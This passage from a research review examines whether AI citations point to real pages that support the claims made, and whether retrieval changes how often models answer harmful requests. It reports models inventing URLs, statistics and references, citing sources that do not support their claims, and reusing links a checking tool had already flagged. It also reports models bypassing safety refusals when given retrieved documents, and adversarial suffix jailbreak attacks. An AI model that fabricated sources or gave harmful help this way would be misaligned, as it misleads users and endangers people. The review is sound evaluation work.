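Rao and colleagues call their estimates of hallucinated links conservative lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that block automated visitors, some of which might be dead. However, when they reopened a sample of these pages in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites, so excluding them lowers the estimates very little.

Other errors push the estimates up. The archive does not cover the whole web, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as hallucinated, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Their main count also treats a failed connection as a non-working link, but in the browser sample, about half of the links with connection errors belonged to working sites.

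*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later study, makes it possible to estimate the size of this error. It collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The records include the search results, which show whether a cited link came from the search engine or from the model. The study applied a similar archive test to both kinds of link. Among links taken from search results, the test labelled 2.0% as hallucinated for ChatGPT, 1.7% for DeepSeek, 1.1% for Claude and 0.3% for Grok. The models cannot have invented these links, because the search engine supplied them. Among ChatGPT's links that were absent from the search results, the test labelled only 1.0% as hallucinated.

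The archive test thus has a false-alarm rate of up to about 2%, and probably higher in Rao and colleagues' version, which counts more kinds of failure as non-working. False alarms could explain much of the 3% at the low end of their range but are unlikely to explain the 13% at the high end. Their estimates may be too high or too low.

Amani and colleagues also tested newer models by sending each the same 1,000 prompts. The archive test flagged 1 of GPT-5.3's 534 links, 6 of Grok 4.3's 4,406 and 121 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 6,790. All of Claude's flagged links had come from its search results. In the donated conversations, 92.7% of the links GPT-4o cited came from search results, compared with 98.5% for GPT-5 and 99.9% for GPT-5.2. Current models seem to rarely invent addresses once they have searched.

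But a model with a search tool does not always use it. GPT-5.3 searched on only 140 of the 1,000 prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825. If a user asks for references and the model skips the search, the much higher rates for answers from memory apply, even though the product advertises web search.

### When the user demands a particular link

A model may also search, fail to find the page and supply an address anyway. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of this that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran in February 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. This made 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first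 three results.

The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited URLs that led to error pages, including 154 of Grok 3's 200. Grok 3 often gave a false URL even when it had identified the right article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but it expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer.

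Some publishers had blocked the tools' web crawlers, which may explain why a tool could not find an article but not why it made up an address. The researchers ran each query once and did not separate invented addresses from pages that had moved. Their results are also much worse than those from ordinary use, where the archive test flagged only 0.3% of Grok's links in the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected. Newer models probably explain some of this difference, as does the task. In ordinary use a model can cite any page it has found, but in the researchers' test it had to give one specific address or admit that it could not.

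### What reaches published papers

Authors can catch invented references before they publish, so test results do not show how many end up in the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that number from 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers searched for each cited title in large scholarly databases, used a language model to remove items that were not academic works, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

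Some references fail such a search for ordinary reasons, such as a misprint or an obscure source, so Zhao and colleagues did not treat every failure as an invention. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they used this earlier level as a baseline. If 1% of references had gone unmatched before and 1.4% did so later, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to language models. The method estimates the share of invented references across a whole collection of papers but does not identify which ones are false.

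By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, three archives of papers not yet peer reviewed. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues extended the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 non-existent citations for 2025 across the four collections. Most were spread across many papers, with only a few in each. Among bioRxiv papers that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the non-existent citations remained in the published version.

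The estimate assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed at their earlier level. The excess was larger in fields where the writing showed more signs of AI use, which supports this assumption but is only a correlation. The data also cannot show whether an author's tool had searched the web. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed by making citations easier to generate. Alternatively, many more authors may have been using language models, which would raise the total even if each model was becoming more reliable.

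Conferences have begun to screen for fabricated citations. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation checkers, the company GPTZero found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Another conference, ICLR, ran an automated checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, but reported a significant rate of false positives. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) notes that a lookup can wrongly flag a real work if the database has not indexed it yet. Rejecting papers based on a failed lookup alone would therefore punish some honest authors.

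### Letting the model check its own links

A system can also check links before anyone reads the answer. Rao and colleagues built urlhealth, an 83-line tool that requests a page and looks for it in the archive if it is missing. They gave it to three models answering 435 of the expert questions, so that each model could test its links and replace the bad ones. The table gives the percentage of links that did not work.

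| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 |

The improvement is large, but the final figures are probably too favourable. The tool could not classify 10–20% of the links, usually because a site blocked it, and it did not count these as failures. If about one in ten of them was dead, as in the researchers' browser sample, the true rates would be one or two percentage points higher. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were probably hallucinated, which is hard to reconcile with 0.6% unless it includes links the model later dropped. GPT-5.1 gave about 11 links per question in this experiment, down from 46 in the earlier test, so some of the improvement may come from counting a smaller, more selective set.

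The tool also depends on the model acting on its warnings. In a preliminary run with GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of the links in the final answers still did not work. The model called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds. An operator could avoid this by having ordinary software delete flagged links, though this would leave some claims without a citation.

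urlhealth also doesn't check the page's content, so a model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with a link to any page that opens, even one that doesn't support the claim.

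## When the cited source is real, does it support the claim?

Real sources often don't support the claims they are cited for. In a 2026 test of deep research agents, nearly every link from the leading models opened a page on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims attached to them. Strict scoring probably lowers these figures, but studies that score differently also find many unsupported claims. Even when a source supports a claim, the model may not have used it to produce that claim, so an operator who edits the source may not change the answer.

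### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined two measures that later studies have widely adopted. Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the text P supports the sentence s, and 0 if it doesn't. In practice φ is another model, trained to judge whether one text implies another. For a sentence s that cites a set of passages C:

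- recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. It does not support the sentence by itself, and the other passages support the sentence without it.
- precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise.

An answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations. Suppose the health website gives the patient this invented answer about the two medicines.

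| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take these medicines together. | A, B | A gives this warning. B covers only the painkiller's effect on blood pressure. | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| The painkiller can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys. | B, C | B covers blood pressure and C covers the kidneys. | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
| One in ten people who take both develops kidney damage. | D | D warns of kidney damage but gives no figure. | 0 | D: 0 |
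| Paracetamol is usually safer. | None | | 0 | |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. The second sentence passes because B and C together support it, although neither does alone. Page D is the citation most likely to mislead the patient, because it is a real page about the right danger and only a careful reader would notice that the page doesn't give the figure.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses a different definition. Its judge counts a citation as precise if the source supports some key points of the sentence. Page D would pass that test, which would raise the answer's precision to at least 80%.

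A useless answer can also get high citation scores. Gao and colleagues showed that a system could score almost perfectly by copying the first passage it retrieved and citing it, so they measured correctness and fluency separately. In their tests, ChatGPT reached 73.6% citation recall and 72.5% citation precision on ambiguous factual questions when given five Wikipedia passages. On "how" and "why" questions from a Reddit forum, even the best models' answers lacked complete support about half the time.

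### Good links and unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, applied a similar test to reports from deep research agents. Their software splits each report into sentences, matches the sentences to the cited URLs and fetches the pages. It then checks whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supports the facts in the claim. A language model makes the last two judgements. The table gives percentages for eight of the 14 models they tested.

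| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

For all 11 frontier models, links worked at least 94% of the time and led to relevant pages at least 80% of the time. A reader who clicks a few links to check a report will therefore learn very little about whether its claims are supported. Newer models again did not always score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

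Differences of a few points between models may not mean much, because each model probably answered only about 30 of the 130 research questions that Onweller and colleagues drew on. The shares of questions for which the models produced cited reports are all multiples of one thirtieth.

They also tested whether more searching helps. They capped GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at different numbers of tool calls (uses of a tool such as web search) and measured the percentage of supported claims.

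| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes it harder for a model to keep track of which source said what. That is plausible, but the headline drops, from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude, depend on the two ends of the table. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls, and another 20 points came between 100 and 150. Between 10 and 100 calls, GPT-5.4 lost about 9 points and Claude about 16.

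The starting scores are also uncertain. The paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment, but 11 supported claims out of 14 would give 78.6%. If that was the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. Scores fall fairly steadily for both models, so more searching probably reduces support, but it is unclear by how much.

### How the scoring rules affect these figures

Several rules in this test could make support look worse than it is. The relevance judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't state whether the judge of factual support had the same limit. If it did, it would have scored 0 for every correct claim whose evidence appeared after that point, because the rules require a 0 when the facts are "absent, or uncertain".

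Another rule in the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often do use one citation for several sentences, but an agent may also add a sentence of its own reasoning that it never meant to source. Under Gao and colleagues' definition of recall, an uncited sentence always scores 0, so applying a later citation to it can't lower its score. But the rule can easily lower the overall score compared with a test that checks only sentences with their own citations.

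The software also judges each sentence-source pair separately. In the invented answer about the two medicines, pages B and C would each fail to support the second sentence because each covers only half of it. On a strict reading, only one of the five pairs would pass, the warning paired with page A, so the answer would score 20% even though it has 50% recall and 60% precision.

Onweller and colleagues did not measure any of these effects, so nobody can correct the figures for them. The rules were the same at every search depth, so they cannot explain the decline by themselves. They could still contribute if deeper searches changed how the models wrote, for example by making them cite more sources per sentence.

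Cutting sources short also matters when the model writing the report is given the shortened text. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small, 4-billion-parameter model write briefs on 63 research questions. An automatic judge found support for 45% of the model's cited claims when it was given 400 characters of each retrieved source, and for 58% when it was given 1,500. An agent that reads 150 pages may well keep less of each page in its context, which could also explain the decline with search depth, though Chaganti did not test this.

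Chaganti also replaced the search results with the papers that experts had cited on the same question. When the model was given 1,500 characters of each source, support stayed at 58%. The model had better papers to cite but described them no more accurately. The 58% excludes sentences without a citation, which were more than half of the sentences in these briefs.

### Which part of an agent makes the mistakes

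Many research agents consist of several models with different jobs. Searchers fetch pages and extract or summarise the useful parts, researchers combine this material into notes, and an orchestrator directs the work and assembles the final report. A claim can lose its source or change meaning at each handover.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced these errors in three leading open-source systems. They used a language model as a judge to compare what each component wrote with what it had received. For each sentence, the judge first looked for supporting text in the input. If there was none, or not enough, the sentence counted as a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge checked whether the supporting text had a source of its own, whether the new sentence had a citation, and whether its citations covered everything it relied on. Failing any of these checks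 counted as a citation error.

The table shows how often the main components made either kind of mistake, as a percentage of the sentences or extracts sampled from 20 research tasks.

| Component | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: extracts from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher: summary of one page | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Searcher: summary of several pages | 62.0 | – | – |
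| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter, which writes chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Components that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. The MS-Agent searcher made the fewest of all, although it ran on GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in that system. This suggests that summarising one page is easier than combining several. The model matters too. TrajectoryKit used a small open model throughout and made many more mistakes than MS-Agent when summarising single pages.

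Hirsch and colleagues then traced the unsupported sentences in the final reports back to the components that made mistakes. In AI-Q, they traced 84.7% of these errors to the orchestrator, even though it made mistakes less than half as often as the researcher. This may be partly because the tracing starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first component that made a mistake. If the researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the error would be attributed only to the orchestrator.

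The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations, which an operator could fix without changing the text. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the web pages behind them. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to sources that did not contain them, like the "one in ten" in the patient's answer.

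Based on these findings, Hirsch and colleagues made two simple changes to AI-Q and tested each separately on 50 tasks. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. Recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The other added an instruction not to use information without citations, which raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Neither change noticeably affected the overall quality of the reports. The recall scores have standard errors of three to four points, so the recall gains of about five points are promising but not certain.

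Their judge used the logged text of each page, so pages that had since changed or become unreachable could not lower the score. It also let several sources jointly support a claim. Even so, recall was only about 60% for AI-Q, and 28.5% and 7.1% for the other two systems. Because missing citations count as failures here, these figures are not directly comparable with those of Onweller and colleagues, but they make it unlikely that scoring rules alone explain the weak support in research reports.

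### How often the automatic checkers are wrong

All these studies rely on models to judge support, and the models make mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues had people label 50 sentences from AI-Q with the type of error, if any. The automatic method chose the same label for 76% of them. With only 50 sentences, the true rate of agreement could be from about 63% to 86%. People don't always agree on these labels either. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.71 between two human annotators and 0.62 between the method and the final human labels.

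The older checker that Gao and colleagues used matched human judgements 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. It was less accurate for precision partly because it missed citations that support only part of a sentence. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but did not publish an error rate.

A checker's errors affect high and low scores differently. Let p be the true share of supported claims, a the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and b the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The measured share of supported claims is then

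m = a·p + (1 − b)(1 − p)

A checker that is right 85% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims would report 78% support when the true figure is 90%, 29% when it is 20%, and 15% when it is zero. If such a checker had produced GPT-5.4's score of 16.7% at 150 tool calls, only about 2% of the model's claims would have had support, which is hard to believe when 99% of the pages were relevant. More likely, this judge rejected supported claims more often than it accepted unsupported ones, as the judges in the FACTS Grounding benchmark did.

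### Checks by journalists

For a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, in 14 languages. Their journalists then rated the answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports that 31% of the 2,709 answers had significant problems with sourcing, compared with 20% for accuracy.

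The 31% covers different kinds of failure, including claims that the cited page did not support, answers with no sources and false statements about where information came from. Gemini accounts for much of it, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no direct link to any source in 42% of its answers.

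The wording of the questions may have made this worse. Each one began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini often wrote "according to" that broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU suggests this explanation but could not confirm it. Users who ask questions without such a request might see fewer of these errors.

Journalists at Switzerland's SRF found that ChatGPT had answered a question about Chinese exports with many figures that appeared in neither of its sources. Georgia's GPB found that Perplexity had treated the broadcaster's lack of coverage of Elon Musk making a Nazi salute as a statement by the broadcaster that he had not made one. Finland's Yle described many references as "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of thorough research but do not support the claims.

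The results for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity look better than those for research agents, but the comparison is loose. The journalists rated whole answers to fairly simple questions and counted only significant problems, while Onweller and colleagues scored every claim in long reports. The assistants may also have improved since. When the BBC compared answers about its own journalism with those from its previous test, the share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%.

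Medical answers can also cite working links that don't fully support them. *SourceCheckup*, an earlier study, tested whether cited sources supported the medical statements in models' answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, reports that the study found valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even when the model used retrieval. The article adds that a source may support a claim and still be inadequate for the person asking. For example, a study of healthy young adults could fully support a sentence about a painkiller but be a poor guide for an older patient with high blood pressure.

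### Whether the source produced the claim

Suppose a model learned in training that the two medicines are dangerous together. It could generate the warning from what it learned, then cite the regulator's matching leaflet. This citation works for a patient, who can check it and find the warning there, but it may not work for the operator. If the regulator later revises the leaflet and the operator updates the index, the model may still give the old advice and cite whatever passage fits best.

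A model can cite a document that supports its statement but did not help cause the model to write it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They count a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and it also helped cause the model to write that statement. Most citation tests check only whether the document supports the statement.

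Some systems are designed to add citations after writing the answer. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from memory and then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, close to the 40.4% when ChatGPT was given passages before answering. But the citations added afterwards gave much weaker support, with citation recall of 26.7% compared with 73.6%.

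When a model writes the citations itself, the finished text does not show whether it used the source. One way to find out is to remove parts of the source material and see what changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in four steps:

1. Split the supplied text into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them and record the probability that the model would still write the same statement.
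3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from which sentences are present.

The formula is

log( f / (1 − f) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here f is the probability of the original statement, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not, and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i contributed. If removing the leaflet's warning cut the probability of the patient's answer from 90% to 10%, the warning's weight would be about 4.4. If the probability fell only to 88%, the weight would be about 0.2, and the answer probably came from the model's training or from elsewhere.

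Usually only a few sentences matter for any one statement, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The method can also expose a misreading by identifying the sentence that led the model to a false claim that nothing in the text supports. The same idea can help trace an answer to a planted document.

ContextCite needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial products do not provide. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) instead removes one document at a time, has the model answer again and compares the wording. In the one case described in detail, removing one of the cited sources barely changed the output, while removing any one of seven uncited sources changed it more. This case illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how common it is, because it involved a small model and the method sets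 its threshold so that about half the documents count as influential for each question.

Removing a source can also fail to reveal that the model used it. If the regulator's leaflet and a hospital page give the same warning, the model can still answer from one when the other is removed.

Wallat and colleagues' test adds text instead of removing it. They had Command R+, a model built for RAG, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a passage the model had not cited for it, and ran the question again. A model that cites a passage for its meaning should ignore such a fragment. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered passage 57% of the time if the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was random.

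Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. As a control, they also measured how often the model cited the same passage without the added phrase. For passages the model had already cited for another sentence, counting every citation gave rates of 79–90% with the phrase and 100% without it, so these rates don't measure post-rationalization.

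Adding the words to relevant but uncited passages moved the citation in 145 of 1,123 sentences (about 13%) from three sets of Wikipedia questions, compared with none in the control. On a fourth set, which used other web pages, the rate was 2.9%. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

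The gap between 13% and 57% is hard to explain. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the phrase reappeared, but even if the model had ignored the altered passage in all the other cases, their figure would still be 36–40%. The two studies used different models, prompts and phrases, any of which could be responsible.

Readers could also dispute what the test measures. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions when it cites the altered passage, because that passage now contains the phrase. The test also can't show that an answer came from memory. The model may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage. The results are good evidence that models sometimes choose citations by matching words, but weaker evidence about where the answers come from.

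Rewarding a model for correct answers does not seem to make it cite sources more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other developers had trained from it this way. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, but it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they normally would.

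Rewarding the citations themselves may work better. In *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the model attaches a record to each sentence, naming the tool result behind it and stating whether the sentence quotes, condenses or infers from it. During training, an answer earns nothing if any of its records fails the checks, even if the answer is correct. This raised the share of traceable records from 77.5% to 93.6%, and correct answers rose from 73.6% to 78.2%. Yu and colleagues measured this on their own benchmark of questions about images, where answers average between two and three sentences. A research report has far more sentences, and under the same rule a single bad citation would cancel the reward for all of them.

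## Does retrieval make answers more or less harmful?

In most tests, models gave harmful help more often with retrieved documents than without them. The increase is largest when the documents contain the answer, but some models also become less safe when the documents are harmless. Models with retrieved documents can still draw on their training, which includes information that their safety rules require them to withhold. The most robust models barely change. Most of this evidence comes from small or older models, so it is weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

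### Harmful questions answered from Wikipedia

An and colleagues tested whether safe documents lead to safe answers by asking eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without documents. In the main RAG condition, they gave the model five paragraphs retrieved from a June 2024 copy of English Wikipedia for each question and instructed it to use only those paragraphs. Meta's Llama Guard 2 then labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

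Eight of the eleven models behaved very differently with documents, mostly by giving far more unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 answers to more than 500. It gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Letting models use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

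An and colleagues then checked whether unsafe documents were the cause. They counted a paragraph as unsafe only if both Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B judged it unsafe, and a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if at least one of them was. By this test, 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for four of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
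|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

For Llama-3-8B, 81.8% of the unsafe answers came from safe documents, mainly because nearly all the sets of retrieved documents were safe. An unsafe set was still four times as likely to lead to an unsafe answer. The questions may explain part of this gap, because most of the unsafe sets were retrieved for questions about malware, which models may answer more readily whatever documents they are given.

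Some of the 7.9% may also come from documents wrongly labeled safe, although An and colleagues reviewed a sample by hand and found the labeling method effective. A document counted as unsafe only if both judges agreed, so a factual paragraph with dangerous details could count as safe if one judge missed them.

Gemma-7B seems to become slightly safer with safe documents, but it was bad at the task. When An and colleagues gave it harmless questions along with documents that contained the answers, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the documents held nothing relevant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 77.8% correctly, the most of the eleven models, so trouble using documents can't explain its low rate of unsafe answers. A model can therefore be good at RAG without becoming much more harmful.

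Retrieval did make one kind of attack harder. Attackers can search automatically for a string of text that makes a model answer a harmful question when added to it. An and colleagues found such strings for Llama-3-8B without documents, but most of them failed once the system added retrieved text. Searching for strings with the documents already in the prompt worked better, but the added strings changed which documents the retriever returned, so many of these attacks failed when the system retrieved documents again.

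### Repurposed text and recalled knowledge

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came from safe documents and noticed two behaviours. In the first, the model put harmless information to harmful use. One document described how police use GPS trackers to monitor vehicles, and the model turned it into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. Another explained why people deny climate change and how to respond to them, and the model used it to write a speech promoting denial. A filter that looks only for dangerous text would be unlikely to remove either document.

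In the second behaviour, the model added information from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues measured how common this is on harmless questions by replacing the retrieved paragraphs with five random ones, so that a model that followed the instruction would get every question wrong. Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8% correctly, and Llama-3-8B answered 0.3%. Llama-3-8B therefore almost always kept to the documents on harmless questions, but it still drew on its training for some harmful ones.

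An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over to RAG prompts. Developers mostly train models to refuse direct requests, whereas a RAG prompt asks the model to combine information from sources. Relevant documents may also lead the model to treat the topic as acceptable, and it may then add information from its training to give a more helpful answer. The researchers based this explanation on reading answers and did not test it experimentally.

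### Separating the answer from the topic

In An and colleagues' study, the documents varied in several ways at once. Some contained the answer, others only discussed the subject, and the search could also miss. RAG-Safety-Bench, which contains only harmful questions, separates these factors. Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed the retriever and put the same questions to the five models from their harmless test under four conditions:

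- The model received no documents.
- One of the documents contained the answer.
- The documents were on the topic but did not contain the answer.
- The documents were random and harmless.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the harmful questions from Wikipedia articles, and the main test used 346 of them, spread fairly evenly over 20 kinds of harm. For a question about making a bomb that could defeat armoured police vehicles, the on-topic documents included Wikipedia's article on blast walls, and the random ones included an article on climate change and birds. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each response with the expected answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered accurately.

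| Model | No documents | Answer included | On topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

All the models withheld the answer far less often when a document supplied it. The source was Wikipedia, which many operators would consider safe to index. The document gives the model information it may have lacked and may also make it more willing to respond, and accuracy alone can't separate these two effects.

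Three safety classifiers also labelled the responses, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted a response as harmful if at least two classifiers flagged it. Harmful responses were again most common when the documents contained the answer and least common with random documents. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful responses about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often than it did without documents, but still very rarely.

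Qwen was the exception, giving clearly more harmful responses with on-topic documents than with none, even though its accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. Many of the additional harmful responses therefore probably contained something other than the expected answer. In one case, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, its response noted that they lacked the information, then listed the steps anyway. With random documents, its response ended after noting that the information was missing.

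Models that used documents better were not more harmful. Phi-4 was the most accurate of the five models on harmless questions with a passage containing the answer, and the least accurate on harmful ones. The two scores correlated at −0.70, but with only five models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five.

### Topic, length or instructions

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, argue that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its content. They compared GPT-4o-mini and four open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with agents that used the same models to search Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of the time without retrieval and 85% as a Wikipedia agent. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 68%. Safety scores changed less, from 4.93 to 4.76 out of 5 for GPT-4o-mini,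 so many of the answers that replaced refusals were probably fairly harmless.

In another experiment with LLaMA-3.2-3B, retrieving a single document lowered safety noticeably, and retrieving ten at a time over four rounds lowered it only slightly more. Yu and colleagues also improved the search, raising the share of relevant documents it found in a separate retrieval test from 16.8% to 49.7%. The agent with the better search was no less safe, and often slightly safer.

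These experiments varied the number of documents and the quality of the search, but did not compare on-topic documents with off-topic ones. The retrieval test used different questions, so its scores don't show how often the agent found a harmful answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser varied the content, and Ministral's accuracy on harmful questions ranged from 0.9% with random documents to 90.7% with the answer present, a difference too large to be explained by the mere presence of text.

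Yu and colleagues also state that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than uncensored models without retrieval. Their results support this for biased answers but rarely for harmful requests. Leaving out agents with extra safety instructions, the agent scored lower than the uncensored model in only 2 of 24 comparisons on harmful requests, both times by less than 0.1 points.

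Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested this more directly. They collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and graded each page on a scale from opposing the request to directly enabling it. Eight open models then fetched a specified page and responded to the request using its content. GPT-4o scored each response from 1, a full refusal, to 5, full compliance. The table shows the mean scores for three of the models and for all eight.

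| Model | No page | Off-topic page | On-topic page opposing the request | On-topic page enabling the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 2.19 | 2.90 | 3.62 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 1.36 | 1.97 | 2.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 2.14 |
| Average of eight | 1.80 | 1.72 | 2.25 | 2.91 |

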